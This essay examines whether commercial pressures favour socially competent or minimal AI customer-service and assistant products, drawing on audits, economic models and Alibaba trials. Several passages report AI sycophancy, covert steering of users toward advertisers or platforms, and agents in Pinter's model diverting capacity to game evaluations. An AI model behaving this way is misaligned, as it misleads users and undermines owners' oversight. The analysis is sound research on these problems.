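# Do commercial pressures favour socially competent or socially minimal AI products?

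## The question, the terms and who pays

Businesses and public agencies buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems to answer customers, keep people company, look after older people and carry out office work. Some of these systems work out what the people they deal with want and adapt to it. Others complete one narrow task, take little account of the person, and usually cost less. Commercial pressure can favour either kind, depending on prices, what buyers can measure, and whether the person who pays also has to deal with the result.

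Suppose a customer returned a coat three weeks ago. The shop's records show her refund as paid, but she hasn't received the money. She opens the chat window on the shop's website and finds a bot with four buttons, one marked "Refund status". She presses it and reads that the shop has refunded her. She types that the money never came, but the bot can't match her sentence to a topic and shows the four buttons again. After three rounds of this, she closes the window.

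Suppose the shop ran a different system with access to the same record. This one infers from her message that she is disputing the record and that repeating it would be useless. It asks which card she used, finds that the refund went to a card she has since cancelled, and tells her so. It isn't authorised to redirect the payment, so it passes her to an employee with a note of what it found. If the money had arrived under an unfamiliar name on her statement, the same system would have told her that she was mistaken.

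A socially competent system is an AI product that infers what the people it deals with want, feel and expect, and acts on this appropriately, which includes disagreeing with them or transferring them to a person (an escalation). The system that traced the card is an example. A socially minimal system, such as the bot with four buttons, is an AI product that completes a narrow task with little or no modelling of the people involved. Many real products fall somewhere between. The distinction does not depend on the technology, so a fluent language model that only quotes the refund policy is also socially minimal.

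TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the inspector general who oversees the US tax agency (the IRS), describes a real bot like the one with four buttons. It serves people with unpaid tax or missing returns, gives preprogrammed answers and uses no generative AI. Auditors typed 53 keywords into its search box, and for 44 of them the bot either failed to recognise the term or gave an insufficient answer. "Debit Card" returned the opening menu, and some terms returned computer code.

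Three years earlier, the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, reported similar complaints from bank customers in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023). It warned that a bot may register a dispute only if the customer uses particular words, and that some bots can only repeat the information the customer is disputing. One customer had been promised a provisional credit twice and had reached a third chat agent, but still saw no dispute on the account.

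### Understanding, warmth and service

People often confuse three things an AI system may do: understand a person, sound warm, and act in the person's interest. Displayed warmth means friendly, validating or caring language. A response may identify a feeling correctly without conveying warmth, or sound supportive while misreading the situation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the research, notes that studies of empathy in language models increasingly score understanding and displayed warmth separately for this reason.

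Warmth can also make service worse. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot replies in 3,667 exchanges from real conversations, making the tone warmer but keeping the content the same, and trained five models on the result. They tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. Error rates rose by about 7 percentage points on average, and by about 12 points when the user's message expressed sadness.

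The warm models were also more prone to sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users beyond what the facts or the users' interests support. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The researchers also trained two of the models to be direct and emotionally neutral, and these did nearly as well as the originals or better. The warm style, rather than retraining itself, therefore caused the extra errors, and a curt system may serve people well.

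A system that understands its users won't necessarily serve them well either. If it can tell when a customer is about to give up, it could use that knowledge to help her or to judge how long it can stall. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how users see chatbots that infer their values from casual conversation, uses the phrase "weaponized empathy" for replies that sound caring but are meant to steer people or extract information. About 65% of the participants accepted that AI can understand human values, while 35% believed it can have them. These figures record users' opinions, and the study did not test a chatbot with a hidden agenda on them, so it does not measure the danger it identifies.

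A system may even influence people without understanding them well. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) found that human participants beat o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, in a tightly controlled task that required reasoning about another party's mental states. In more realistic settings, o3 persuaded human targets as well as people did, or better. Newer models may reason better about minds, but firms evidently do not need to wait for that to steer customers towards a decision.

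Some services need neither understanding nor warmth. If a shop's website refunds every returned coat within a minute, to a card the customer confirms, a refund button is enough. The argument for social competence applies to customers with problems the button can't solve.

### Who buys, who uses and who bears the harm

The shop chose the bot that the woman with the coat had to deal with, and it weighed its own costs in choosing. This is the buyer-user split, in which one party pays for a system and another has to deal with it. The split would matter less if customers could compare service before committing. The CFPB observed that they often cannot, because they may not discover the limits of a bank's chatbot until something goes wrong, and that this undercuts banks that invest in good support. Good support also tends to be expensive, a trade-off that the operations professor Christian Terwiesch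 described to Knowledge at Wharton.

The split takes a different form in each of four markets. One is the market for enterprise agents, which are AI systems that companies use to carry out multi-step work in their own operations, such as processing invoices or monitoring prices.

| Market | Who usually buys | Who uses | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | A company or public agency | Its customers, claimants or taxpayers | The customer first; the company later, if customers leave |
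| Consumer chatbots | The user, by subscription; advertisers, where the service is free | The user | The user, and sometimes people close to the user |
| Elder care | Relatives, care homes, insurers or public bodies | The older person, often with a carer | The older person, and carers who have to step in |
| Enterprise agents | The employer | Employees who set the tasks | The employer, and outsiders whom the agent's actions reach |

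A subscriber to a consumer chatbot is both buyer and user, but the developer still decides how the chatbot responds and profits when people keep talking to it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) treats this as a conflict of interest of the kind the law recognises between a trustee and a beneficiary, and as a breach of loyalty whether or not any harm results. Correcting one bad behaviour doesn't remove the conflict, because the developer makes the next decision with the same interest. Advertising adds another paying party. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that a conversational agent could put an advertiser's interests ahead of the user's without the user knowing, and proposes requiring agents to disclose such conflicts.

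The buyer's priority over the user can be built into an AI product. A company that deploys a language model normally adds a system prompt, standing instructions that go to the model along with whatever the user types. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a specification for model behaviour that ranks the deploying platform's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third. Under that ranking, a shopping agent with a hidden instruction to prefer certain sellers would pass over a lower price elsewhere, and so would work at least partly for the platform. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that engineering alone cannot settle such conflicts, because somebody has to decide whose interests come first.

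An enterprise agent may harm people or firms that have no dealings with the company that bought it. In an example from *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a company misconfigures a price-monitoring agent, which floods another firm's servers with requests. The other firm can see the traffic but, unlike a customer using a shop's bad chatbot, cannot tell which company is responsible.

### What the buyer counts

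A buyer that never talks to its own bot has to judge it by numbers. The containment rate is the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a human employee, whether or not the problem was solved. The resolution rate is the share in which the problem was solved. The repeat contact rate is the share of customers who come back about the same problem within a set number of days.

In a hypothetical case, 100 customers bring refund problems to the shop. The bot solves 50 of them, 30 customers give up, and 20 reach an employee, who solves every case. Containment is 80% and resolution is 70%. If the shop then removes the link to the employee and those 20 customers also give up, containment rises to 100% and resolution falls to 50%. A manager who looked only at containment would conclude that the bot had improved.

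Companies that sell these systems know about the problem. Ada, a vendor of customer-service automation, calls containment "deeply misleading" because it counts a customer who quits in frustration as a success. According to *Conversations Dashboard*, in the Kore.ai platform's documentation, a session counts as contained even if the agent sends several messages and the user never replies.

Resolution is a better measure if somebody checks that the problem has gone away, but often nobody does. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, a guide to its Copilot Studio software, distinguishes "resolved confirmed" from "resolved implied". When a generative agent runs the conversation, a session counts as "resolved implied" if it times out while the agent is not waiting for the user's input. Fin, an AI customer-service agent, costs $0.99 per resolution. According to its pricing page, that covers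 "assumed" resolutions, in which the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. The page confirms that this includes frustrated customers who simply leave.

As a safeguard, Fin escalates by default when it detects frustration, and the vendor does not charge for that. The vendor also cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation. But the published rule does not mention customers who telephone the company instead, and the vendor earns 99 cents for each frustrated customer the system fails to detect.

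Public agencies have no competitors, and they are no stricter than companies about what they count as resolved. IRS employees can close a live chat as "resolved or deflected" whether they answered the taxpayer's question or referred the taxpayer to another part of the agency. The IRS also leaves out chats that people abandon before an employee joins. When auditors at TIGTA included those chats, they found that 54% of about 636,000 chats in 2023 and 2024 had ended unresolved, though they warned that the underlying data were unreliable.

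Another watchdog asked the IRS to measure whether its bots solve people's problems. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the IRS replied that it already surveys the bots' users. Although the tax-collection bot's closing message said, "We are collecting the information to help improve our service," TIGTA had asked for that bot's survey results and learned that officials neither collected nor reviewed them.

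The US Social Security Administration has a similar gap. Its Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) found that automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in fiscal year 2025, up from about 300,000 the year before, and that the agency counts these callers as served. Of the callers who answered its post-call survey, 87% said the agency had resolved their issue at first contact. Callers who dealt only with automation do not get that survey, although they can comment on the agency's website.

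Repeat contacts are harder to manipulate, because the company can count them without asking anyone's opinion. They also help show whether a problem was resolved, which ratings can miss. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, tracked repeat contacts. In one comparison, customers rated AI-assisted chats lower than chats handled entirely by employees but came back no more often, which suggests that they disliked the manner but got the answer. However, the measure misses customers who give up on a refund and shop elsewhere.

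### Two views of "aligned"

Researchers usually judge whether an AI system behaves as it should by asking whether it is "aligned", but they disagree on what that means. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that much current research defines alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". By that definition, the bot with four buttons is aligned if the shop intended it to keep customers away from employees. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects that an intention may be an explicit instruction, a broader goal or an outcome the user would have endorsed, and that people can easily reconstruct it afterwards to fit what happened.

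*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) sorts the meanings of "aligned" into three ideals. Under Task Reliability, a system is aligned if it does what we want it to do. Under Social Judiciousness, it is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society, in the setting where people use it. Under Takeover Avoidance, it is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world; the fear is that a very capable system could escape human control. A recommender that maximises clicks and makes people addicted meets Task Reliability but fails Social Judiciousness.

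On one view, closest to Social Judiciousness, a system needs social judgement to behave well. It has to understand norms, feelings and circumstances before it can respect them, and many harms, including the one to the customer with the coat, come from systems too crude to do so. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) reviews 281 papers on the subject and organises the field around values, moral judgments and socially enforced norms.

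On the other view, a narrow system is safer because it can do less. A system with only four buttons cannot flatter anyone, exploit a lonely person or talk a customer out of a valid claim. Jha and colleagues call these dangers "harms from misdirected competence", and show how a change that serves one ideal may undermine another. For example, developers might make a model less sycophantic by giving it better access to the facts, so that it can push back against users. That could also increase the model's awareness of its own situation, which worries people who fear an AI takeover. Those who favour social judgement can answer that a crude bot used by millions does a great deal of damage without manipulating anyone. Their opponents can reply that the people harmed by such a bot at least know they are stuck.

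"Aligned deployed behaviour" means conduct in real use that serves the user's considered interests and does not harm others, which is different from obeying the buyer. The definition leaves this dispute open, because a socially minimal system could meet it in a simple task and a socially competent one could fail to.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Randomised trials can show how a system affects ratings, repeat contacts or sales, but not whether companies will pay for the better one. Surveys record stated preference, which is what people say they want. Purchase and usage records show revealed preference, which is what people choose or pay for. When the buyer isn't the user, a purchase record shows the buyer's preference, so a care home's order for robots is little evidence of what its residents would have picked. Laboratory tests of models show how a system responds to a given instruction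 or commercial goal, but not how many companies give it that instruction.

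## Economic theory: when a buyer pays for social understanding

A company that buys a customer-service system will pay for social understanding as long as it earns or saves the company more than it costs. The value of that understanding to the customer affects the decision only indirectly.

### The buyer's calculation

Let *s* stand for how socially competent a system is, starting at zero for a bot with four buttons. The buyer chooses *s* to make this sum as large as possible:

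savings(*s*) + *k* × user benefit(*s*) − cost(*s*)

Savings are mostly the wages of employees who no longer handle the contact. User benefit is the money value of the system to the person who deals with it, such as a recovered refund or a saved half-hour. Cost covers the licence, the computing and the work of connecting the system to the company's records. The number *k* is the share of the user's benefit that reaches the buyer's accounts. At *k* = 0 the buyer counts only its own savings and costs, and at *k* = 1 it also gains a dollar for every dollar of user benefit.

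The buyer adds competence until the next step would cost more than it brings in. The best stopping point for the buyer and user together is where the next step would cost more than the savings plus the user's full benefit. If *k* is below 1 and users gain from more competence, the buyer stops too early.

Easy switching raises *k*, because an annoyed customer can take her money elsewhere. Repeat custom raises it too, because a shop that hopes to sell someone a coat every few years has more to lose from one bad chat than an airport souvenir stall does. Liability works differently, since a court or regulator makes the company pay for the user's loss. *k* can exceed 1. If a customer wastes ten minutes on a bad bot and then cancels her phone contract, the company may lose far more than she did.

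*k* is lower when customers cannot switch providers. Taxpayers, for example, have to deal with the tax agency however bad its bot is. *k* also falls when nobody can observe the quality of the service, because customers cannot reward a difference they don't see. In disputes over money, *k* can drop below zero. If a customer gives up on a valid refund claim, the shop keeps the money, so a bot that helped her would lose the shop money.

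The formula is too simple because it treats competence as one quantity that always helps the user. If stalling customers saves the company money, a buyer with a low *k* may pay for understanding and use it against them.

### A worked example

The figures here are invented. A company receives 100,000 contacts a month, and each contact that reaches an employee costs $6. Every customer whose problem the bot fails to solve goes on to an employee.

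| | Minimal bot | Competent bot |
|---|---|---|
| Price per contact | $0.10 | $0.60 |
| Share of contacts solved | 50% | 65% |
| Monthly bill for the bot | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Contacts that reach an employee | 50,000 | 35,000 |
| Monthly cost of employees | $300,000 | $210,000 |
| Total | $310,000 | $270,000 |

The competent bot saves the company $40,000 a month more than the minimal bot, even though it costs six times as much. The company would therefore prefer it without caring about its customers. The extra 50 cents per contact raises the share of contacts solved by 15 percentage points, which is worth paying for as long as an employee's time costs more than about $3.33 per contact. A company with much cheaper labour would choose the minimal bot.

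Now suppose 30,000 of the customers the minimal bot fails give up before they reach an employee. Only 20,000 get through, so the company's total cost falls from $310,000 to $130,000. The minimal bot is now $140,000 cheaper than the competent one, although it solves no more problems than before. The competent bot is cheaper only if each customer who gives up costs the company more than about $4.67.

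If giving up costs each customer $20, the company must bear at least 23% of that loss before it prefers the competent bot. With *k* at 10%, it would count $60,000 in lost goodwill, bringing the minimal bot's monthly cost to $190,000, and would still buy that bot. If the customers' full loss of $600,000 is counted, the minimal bot costs $730,000 a month and the competent one $270,000.

The $4.67 threshold depends on the generous assumption that nobody gives up on the competent bot. If 60% of customers with unsolved problems gave up on each bot, the competent bot would lose 21,000 customers and cost $144,000. It would cost $14,000 more than the minimal bot but lose 9,000 fewer customers, so it would be the better choice once a lost customer cost the company more than about $1.56. A buyer therefore needs to know how many people give up on each system and what happens to them afterwards.

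### Quality, measurement and trust

A company that responds to its customers may respond to the wrong ones, a problem Michael Spence analysed in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). A firm that charges everybody the same price can profit from better quality only by raising the price or selling more. The customer closest to leaving limits how much it can raise the price. The firm therefore values an improvement at what that customer would pay for it, multiplied by the number of customers, whereas the improvement's value to society is the sum of what each customer would pay.

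A hypothetical bank has 1,000 account holders. Of these, 900 would never bother to switch banks, and a competent support system is worth $10 a year to each of them. The other 100 are close to leaving and value it at $2 a year. If the bank wants to keep everyone, it can raise its annual fee by only $2, which brings in $2,000. The system is worth $9,200 to the customers together, but if it costs $5,000 the bank won't buy it.

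A company can also supply too much of a feature. If the subscribers most likely to cancel a chatbot are the ones who most enjoy flattery, the company will supply more flattery than its subscribers as a whole would pay for. Spence's result is weaker where firms can charge different prices for different levels of service, as a bank does when it sells better support with a premium account.

Inside the company, somebody has to choose and run the system, often with a bonus attached to a number. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied such bonuses in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee divides effort between tasks, and the employer may be able to measure only one of them. A bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the other if the two compete for the same time. When the employer cannot measure the second task at all, the best bonus rate for the first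 is

(*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) ÷ (1 + *r* × *σ*² × (*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The *C* terms describe how the employee's cost of effort rises, and the ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of effort the employee takes away from the unmeasured task when putting one more unit into the measured one. The denominator shrinks the bonus if the employee dislikes risk (*r*) and the measure is noisy (*σ*²). If both tasks are equally valuable and each extra unit of effort on the measured task takes one unit away from the unmeasured task, the numerator is zero and the employer should pay a salary with no bonus.

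Companies measure a head of customer service on containment, but often not on whether customers' problems are solved. A bonus for containment gives the manager a reason to hide the link customers use to reach an employee. The company could drop the bonus or also measure whether problems are solved, for example by counting repeat contacts. Pricing per resolved case can give vendors a similar incentive.

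Holmström and Milgrom's case for a plain salary relies on people doing a reasonable amount of unmeasured work without a bonus. That is plausible for many employees, but much less so for software that a company tunes automatically to raise a single number.

Measurement is even harder for someone outside the company. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows how a market can collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to the seller and one and a half times that to a buyer, so every car should change hands. But at any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value a car of that quality at only three-quarters of *p*, so nobody buys.

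Used-car buyers learn the quality of the car after they buy it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni described another category, credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge cheaply even after using them. A patient whose surgeon has removed her appendix cannot tell from her recovery whether she needed the operation. Much of what a socially competent system does is similarly hard to judge. A user who receives confident, sympathetic advice on a tax question may never find out that it was wrong, and the company that bought the system may never learn why a customer stopped writing.

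Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and licensing can keep such markets going. They help only if somebody eventually checks the quality, and how people check matters a great deal.

### Why an assistant may gain by agreeing

One explanation of sycophancy is user demand, since users like to hear that they are right. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) gives another, in which agreeing with users earns the company nothing directly.

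A user asks an assistant about her taxes, and the assistant can correctly predict the answer she expects. The company has advertised the assistant's accuracy, perhaps based on its performance in mathematics, but she doesn't know whether it is as accurate as advertised on tax. The company wants her to believe it is, because she will leave once she is convinced otherwise.

When the evidence points far from the buyer's guess, an accurate source gives an answer far from that guess. An honest but weak source stays closer to the guess, because its evidence deserves less weight. Answers far from the guess are therefore a sign of accuracy, and a company with a weak assistant can gain by moving its answers further from the guess than the evidence warrants.

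Suppose a user expects a deduction of $1,000 and the assistant's honest estimate is $1,400. In the paper's illustration, an honest source as good as advertised would give its own evidence a weight of 0.97 against the user's guess, but the actual assistant's evidence deserves only 0.3. With those values, if she never checks answers, the company does best when the assistant stretches the $400 difference by about 80% and answers $1,719. The best answer for the company falls to about $1,476 if she checks a quarter of all answers, regardless of what they are, and to about $1,425 if she checks every one. Even when she checks, a slight exaggeration barely hurts the company and makes the assistant look more accurate.

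The result changes if she accepts answers close to her guess and checks the surprising ones. A check harms the weak assistant on average, because its answers tend to be further from the truth than an accurate source's. She rarely checks answers near her guess, so the company gains by moving answers towards it. If the chance of a check rises steeply enough with surprise, the company gains more this way than by exaggerating, for at least some answers. In the paper's illustration, the chance of a check rises from zero at her guess to a quarter far away from it. The company's best policy is then to move about 85% of answers towards her guess and exaggerate only the most surprising ones.

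Bolder advertising makes sycophancy worse, because a check does more damage to a company that has promised more. Sycophancy is strongest when the assistant's real accuracy is somewhere between zero and the advertised level. Near zero, honest answers bunch around the user's guess, so the company has to spread them out to make the assistant look informed. Sycophancy also declines as real accuracy approaches the advertised level.

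Cheng and Reshidi conclude that a company could remove every reward for agreement from training and still have this incentive. More checking doesn't solve the problem either, because checking all answers equally replaces flattery with exaggeration.

The argument rests on strong assumptions about both sides. The company commits to a rule for turning evidence into answers, and the user knows the rule and weighs each answer by exact probabilities. A check reveals the truth perfectly. Few real users know anything about such rules, and the paper has no data on how they check answers. The argument also assumes that the assistant can tell what the user believes. A search tool that ignores the user's opinion cannot slant its answers towards that opinion, so the harm in this argument depends on the assistant's ability to read the user.

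### When competition protects the user

Rival providers might correct one another's distortions. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when a user can do as well among several self-interested providers as with one that fully shares her aims. In their example, a doctor consults medical AI systems that different drug companies have built or sponsored. Each system aims to help the patient recover but also favours its sponsor's drugs. Because one company's sales come at its rivals' expense, the biases cancel out, and the average of the systems' aims matches the doctor's.

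The general condition requires some weighted average of the providers' aims to match the user's to within an error *ε*, for every action she might take and every state of the world. No single provider has to come close to her aims. In the version most like ordinary purchasing, each provider fixes how its system will behave, and the user evaluates them all and deals only with the best. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium she does at most 2*ε* worse than she would with a perfectly aligned provider. If *ε* is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, she loses no more than 0.10.

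The proof is by contradiction and starts from the assumption that she does clearly worse than that. Any provider could then win her by switching to the behaviour that suits her best. In an equilibrium no provider gains by changing, so each must like the present outcome at least as much as the one that is best for her. The present outcome must then also score at least as well on the weighted average of their aims. But that average is almost identical to her own aims, on which the present outcome scores clearly worse.

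To see whether the condition is realistic, the researchers wrote 100 variants of one prompt and treated each as an imperfectly aligned provider. The best weighted combination had about 52% lower error than the best single variant on 1,000 moral scenarios, and over 70% lower error on film ratings. A plain average did worse than the best single variant on films, so the weights matter. This is thin evidence about real companies, because all the variants ran on the same kind of model and the "user" in the moral scenarios was also a language model. In a more realistic test on opinion surveys, combinations of nine models matched individual Americans' answers better than any one model did.

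The main difficulty is that the biases have to differ. If every vendor of support bots profits when customers give up, or every chatbot company profits from longer conversations, any weighted average of their aims contains the same bias, and adding another vendor with the same business model would not remove it.

The providers in the model also care about what the user eventually does, whoever advises her, as a drug company cares about what doctors prescribe, whereas a company that depends on subscriptions cares about being chosen. The model also requires the user to evaluate every system accurately, which buyers of credence goods cannot do. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is highly stylised and assumes that she makes the best possible use of what the systems tell her.

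They mention that the user's employer might choose the provider. This matters when the buyer and the user are different, because the theorem's guarantee applies to whoever chooses. When a shop picks the bot, competition among vendors serves the shop's aims, and customers benefit only as far as *k* allows.

### Customers who exaggerate their anger

A bot that detects anger could offer an upset customer compensation or transfer her to a human agent. Once customers learn this, they have a reason to sound angrier than they are. In the doctoral dissertation *Algorithms and User Behaviors*, Yu (2023) works out how a company should respond.

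Each customer has a natural level of anger, *η*, and some skill at exaggerating, *γ*. Expressing anger of *x* costs her (*x* − *η*)²/*γ* in effort, so a small exaggeration is cheap and a large one is expensive. The software reads *x* with some error. The company pays compensation equal to a fixed amount plus *β* times the reading, and it announces *β* in advance. If *s* now stands for the value she places on each unit of compensation, she does best to express

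*x* = *η* + (*s*/2) × *β* × *γ*

A customer with a natural anger of 5, a skill of 1 and a stake of 2 will express anger of 6 if *β* is 1, and 5.5 if *β* is one half. The company loses money when compensation is above or below the level appropriate to her natural anger. It also loses money when expressed anger spreads, for instance through public reviews.

In a private channel such as a phone call, where nothing spreads, the company always gains by responding at least slightly to detected anger, even if the software detects it poorly. This is because when the response, *β*, is small, the benefit of telling customers apart grows in proportion to *β*, while the losses from error and exaggeration grow only with its square. If public anger is costly enough, the company should ignore detected anger and pay everyone the same.

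Between those extremes, the best policy is often a muted response. If the angriest customers tend to be the best at exaggerating, or if the two traits are unrelated, *β* should stay below 1. If the calmer customers are better at exaggerating, the best *β* may be above 1.

Yu proves that in customer care a noisier detector always costs the company money, even though noise discourages exaggeration. A company that wants less exaggeration can lower *β* and keep its accurate readings. Customers, on average, gain from a weaker detector, because the company relies on it less and they waste less effort on exaggerating. A weaker detector can raise or lower the combined payoff to the company and its customers. It tends to raise it when customers have a lot at stake and lower it when they have little.

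*How Can (A)I Help You?*, the Texas McCombs business school's account of the research, presents this finding under the heading "Weak beats strong". That can be true for society, but a company that bought poor software because of it would lose money. However, *When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users*, the journal version by Yu, Xue, Jia and Tan, reports that noise may raise profits in another use, monitoring employees.

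When adopting the technology is profitable, the company responds to anger more strongly than is best for the company and its customers combined, because it ignores the effort customers put into exaggerating their anger. Customers who are naturally angry and good at exaggerating gain, and the others lose. Yu therefore argues for regulating how companies use emotional data rather than banning the technology.

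The model makes the odd assumption that the right compensation depends on a customer's anger, so a calm customer who has lost $300 gets less than a furious one who has lost $3. A system that traced a missing refund to a cancelled card would have less need to detect how angry the customer was, and a payment record would be harder for her to fake than a mood. Yu's warning therefore applies to companies that buy emotion detection instead of tools that can identify the customer's problem.

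### When prices restrain an enterprise agent

An enterprise AI agent may fail to serve even the firm that buys it. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which firms give computing capacity to AI agents. An agent can divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem behind it. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and the score it gets from the unauthorised task. The firm's owner knows this but cannot control how the agent divides the capacity.

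Prices partly limit how much capacity AI agents divert from their assigned work. When agents throughout the economy divert capacity, they do less of the useful work that employees combine with their own, so firms want fewer employees and wages fall. An extra unit of useful AI work then earns more profit, because such work is scarcer and the labour used with it is cheaper. This gives an agent that cares about profit more reason to do its assigned work.

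Diversion also raises the chance of a common loss, a disaster that destroys part of every firm's income. For example, one firm's agents might attack another's systems. Such a loss reduces profits but not the agent's score. As the loss becomes more likely, useful work is worth less to the agent relative to the score, so the agent diverts more.

With one set of illustrative values, the two forces balance when agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The 35% balance is unstable because small errors in what agents expect others to do push the economy away from it. The chance of a common loss is roughly 14% when agents divert 3% of capacity and about 99% when they divert 87%. At 87%, an extra unit of useful work is worth about five times as much as at 3%, but agents still divert capacity because owners can expect to keep only about 2% of their profits.

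Those values include a loss that wipes out 99% of output, so they show what is possible rather than what is likely. Pinter also asked frontier AI models for plausible values. Their central answers, which are guesses rather than measurements, gave a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion. An agent that gives the score little enough weight diverts nothing, so an agent can have a misaligned objective and never act on it.

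In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive to their agents. If every firm does this, wages rise, useful AI work earns less, and part of the improvement disappears. Spending less on additional capacity and more on verification can still make people better off. But no firm has enough reason to make this change alone, because the lower risk of a common loss benefits every firm.

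The restraint works only on agents that care about profit, and only if wages and prices adjust. In this model, work is "useful" if it earns the owner money, so an agent that wears down people with valid claims may count as useful. Market prices may keep agents loyal to their buyers without making those buyers more considerate of their customers.

### Predictions that the data can test

The theories do not agree on a single winner, but they do predict where each kind of system should sell.

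- Companies should buy more competence where customers can leave easily and often come back, and less where customers are captive. If monopolies and public agencies bought systems as good as those of competitive firms, *k* would matter less than the model implies.
- Savings alone should be enough to sell competent systems where employees are expensive and unsolved contacts really do reach them. Where many people give up instead, cheap bots should hold their ground, especially in companies that reward containment.
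- Warm language should sell better than sound judgement when buyers can notice the first and cannot check the second. Elder care, with its buyer-user split, is a good place to look.
- Sycophancy should vary by topic. It should be stronger where people check only the answers that surprise them, and it should survive the removal of direct rewards for agreement. If it disappeared along with those rewards, Cheng and Reshidi's explanation would be unnecessary.
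- A new competitor should help users if it earns its money differently from the others. Another company that profits from longer conversations should make little difference.
- Complaints should become angrier after customers learn that anger brings compensation, without any rise in the number of real problems.
- Buyers of enterprise agents should pay readily to prevent mistakes that cost them money, and much less to prevent harm to outsiders, unless the law makes them liable for it.

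## Randomised trials in customer service

Comparing customers who used a company's bot with those who reached an employee may make the bot look better than it is, because people who insist on an employee tend to have harder problems. A randomised trial avoids this by leaving the assignment to chance. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has run two such trials on Taobao, its main shopping site, where about 38,000 people answered customers' messages in 2024. One tested an AI system that dealt with customers itself, and the other tested an AI tool that drafted messages for workers to send, edit or ignore.

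### An AI system that answers customers itself

Alibaba developed the autonomous system in May 2024 using a large language model. The system infers the problem from the customer's orders and earlier chats, asks follow-up questions, and offers a solution from the company's standard procedures, which human workers also follow. It falls between socially minimal and socially competent, because it tries to work out what the customer wants but has a fixed list of remedies. Monitoring software checks for signs of frustration and for requests outside the system's range, and passes those chats to the supervising worker, who can also step in unprompted.

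*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports a trial that ran from 15 to 31 August 2024 with 647 workers. Of these, 302 supervised the AI and handled their other chats themselves, while the other 345 handled all their chats themselves. The records cover 680,676 chats, including two weeks of baseline data. Alibaba classed only 5.8% of the chats as suitable for AI, and the AI took on 11,507.

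In the suitable chats, the AI reduced the average duration by about 15%. The paper gives the reduction as 16.8%, but that figure is a coefficient from a regression on the logarithm of duration. Customers' ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The repeat contact rate, which Alibaba measures over seven days, rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points. This rise was not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence of no change, because the rise was 2.5 points and significant when the researchers analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day.

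The AI did not have a high standard to meet. Across all the chats in the study, 43% led to a repeat contact within a week, and the average rating was 3.57.

Customers whose problems were unsuitable for AI still benefited slightly from it. When their worker had the AI to handle some of the simple requests, their chats were 1.8% shorter and their ratings were 0.091 points higher. Workers with the AI switched between chats less often and spent about six seconds less away from each customer.

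### When workers took over

The researchers also matched chats handled by the AI to control-group chats on characteristics including the type of problem, the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past performance. The table shows how the AI chats differed from their matches, with the paper's duration coefficients converted to ordinary percentages. For chats that the AI finished alone, the paper gives a 64.6% reduction in duration, which converts to about 48%.

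| How the AI's part of the chat ended | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No significant change | 0.858 lower |
| Software detected a request beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | 21% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
| The worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.524 lower |
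| Software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6 points higher | 0.928 lower |

Workers took over about two-thirds of the chats, even though Alibaba had already selected the requests it thought the AI could handle. After technical failures, they preserved service quality, but the chats took longer. They were much less successful with customers who had become frustrated.

One reason is that the workers tried less hard. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. According to a language model's scoring of the transcripts, they took the initiative in 44% of chats after emotional escalations, compared with 58% after technical ones. They also asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions after emotional escalations, though their empathy scores were about the same.

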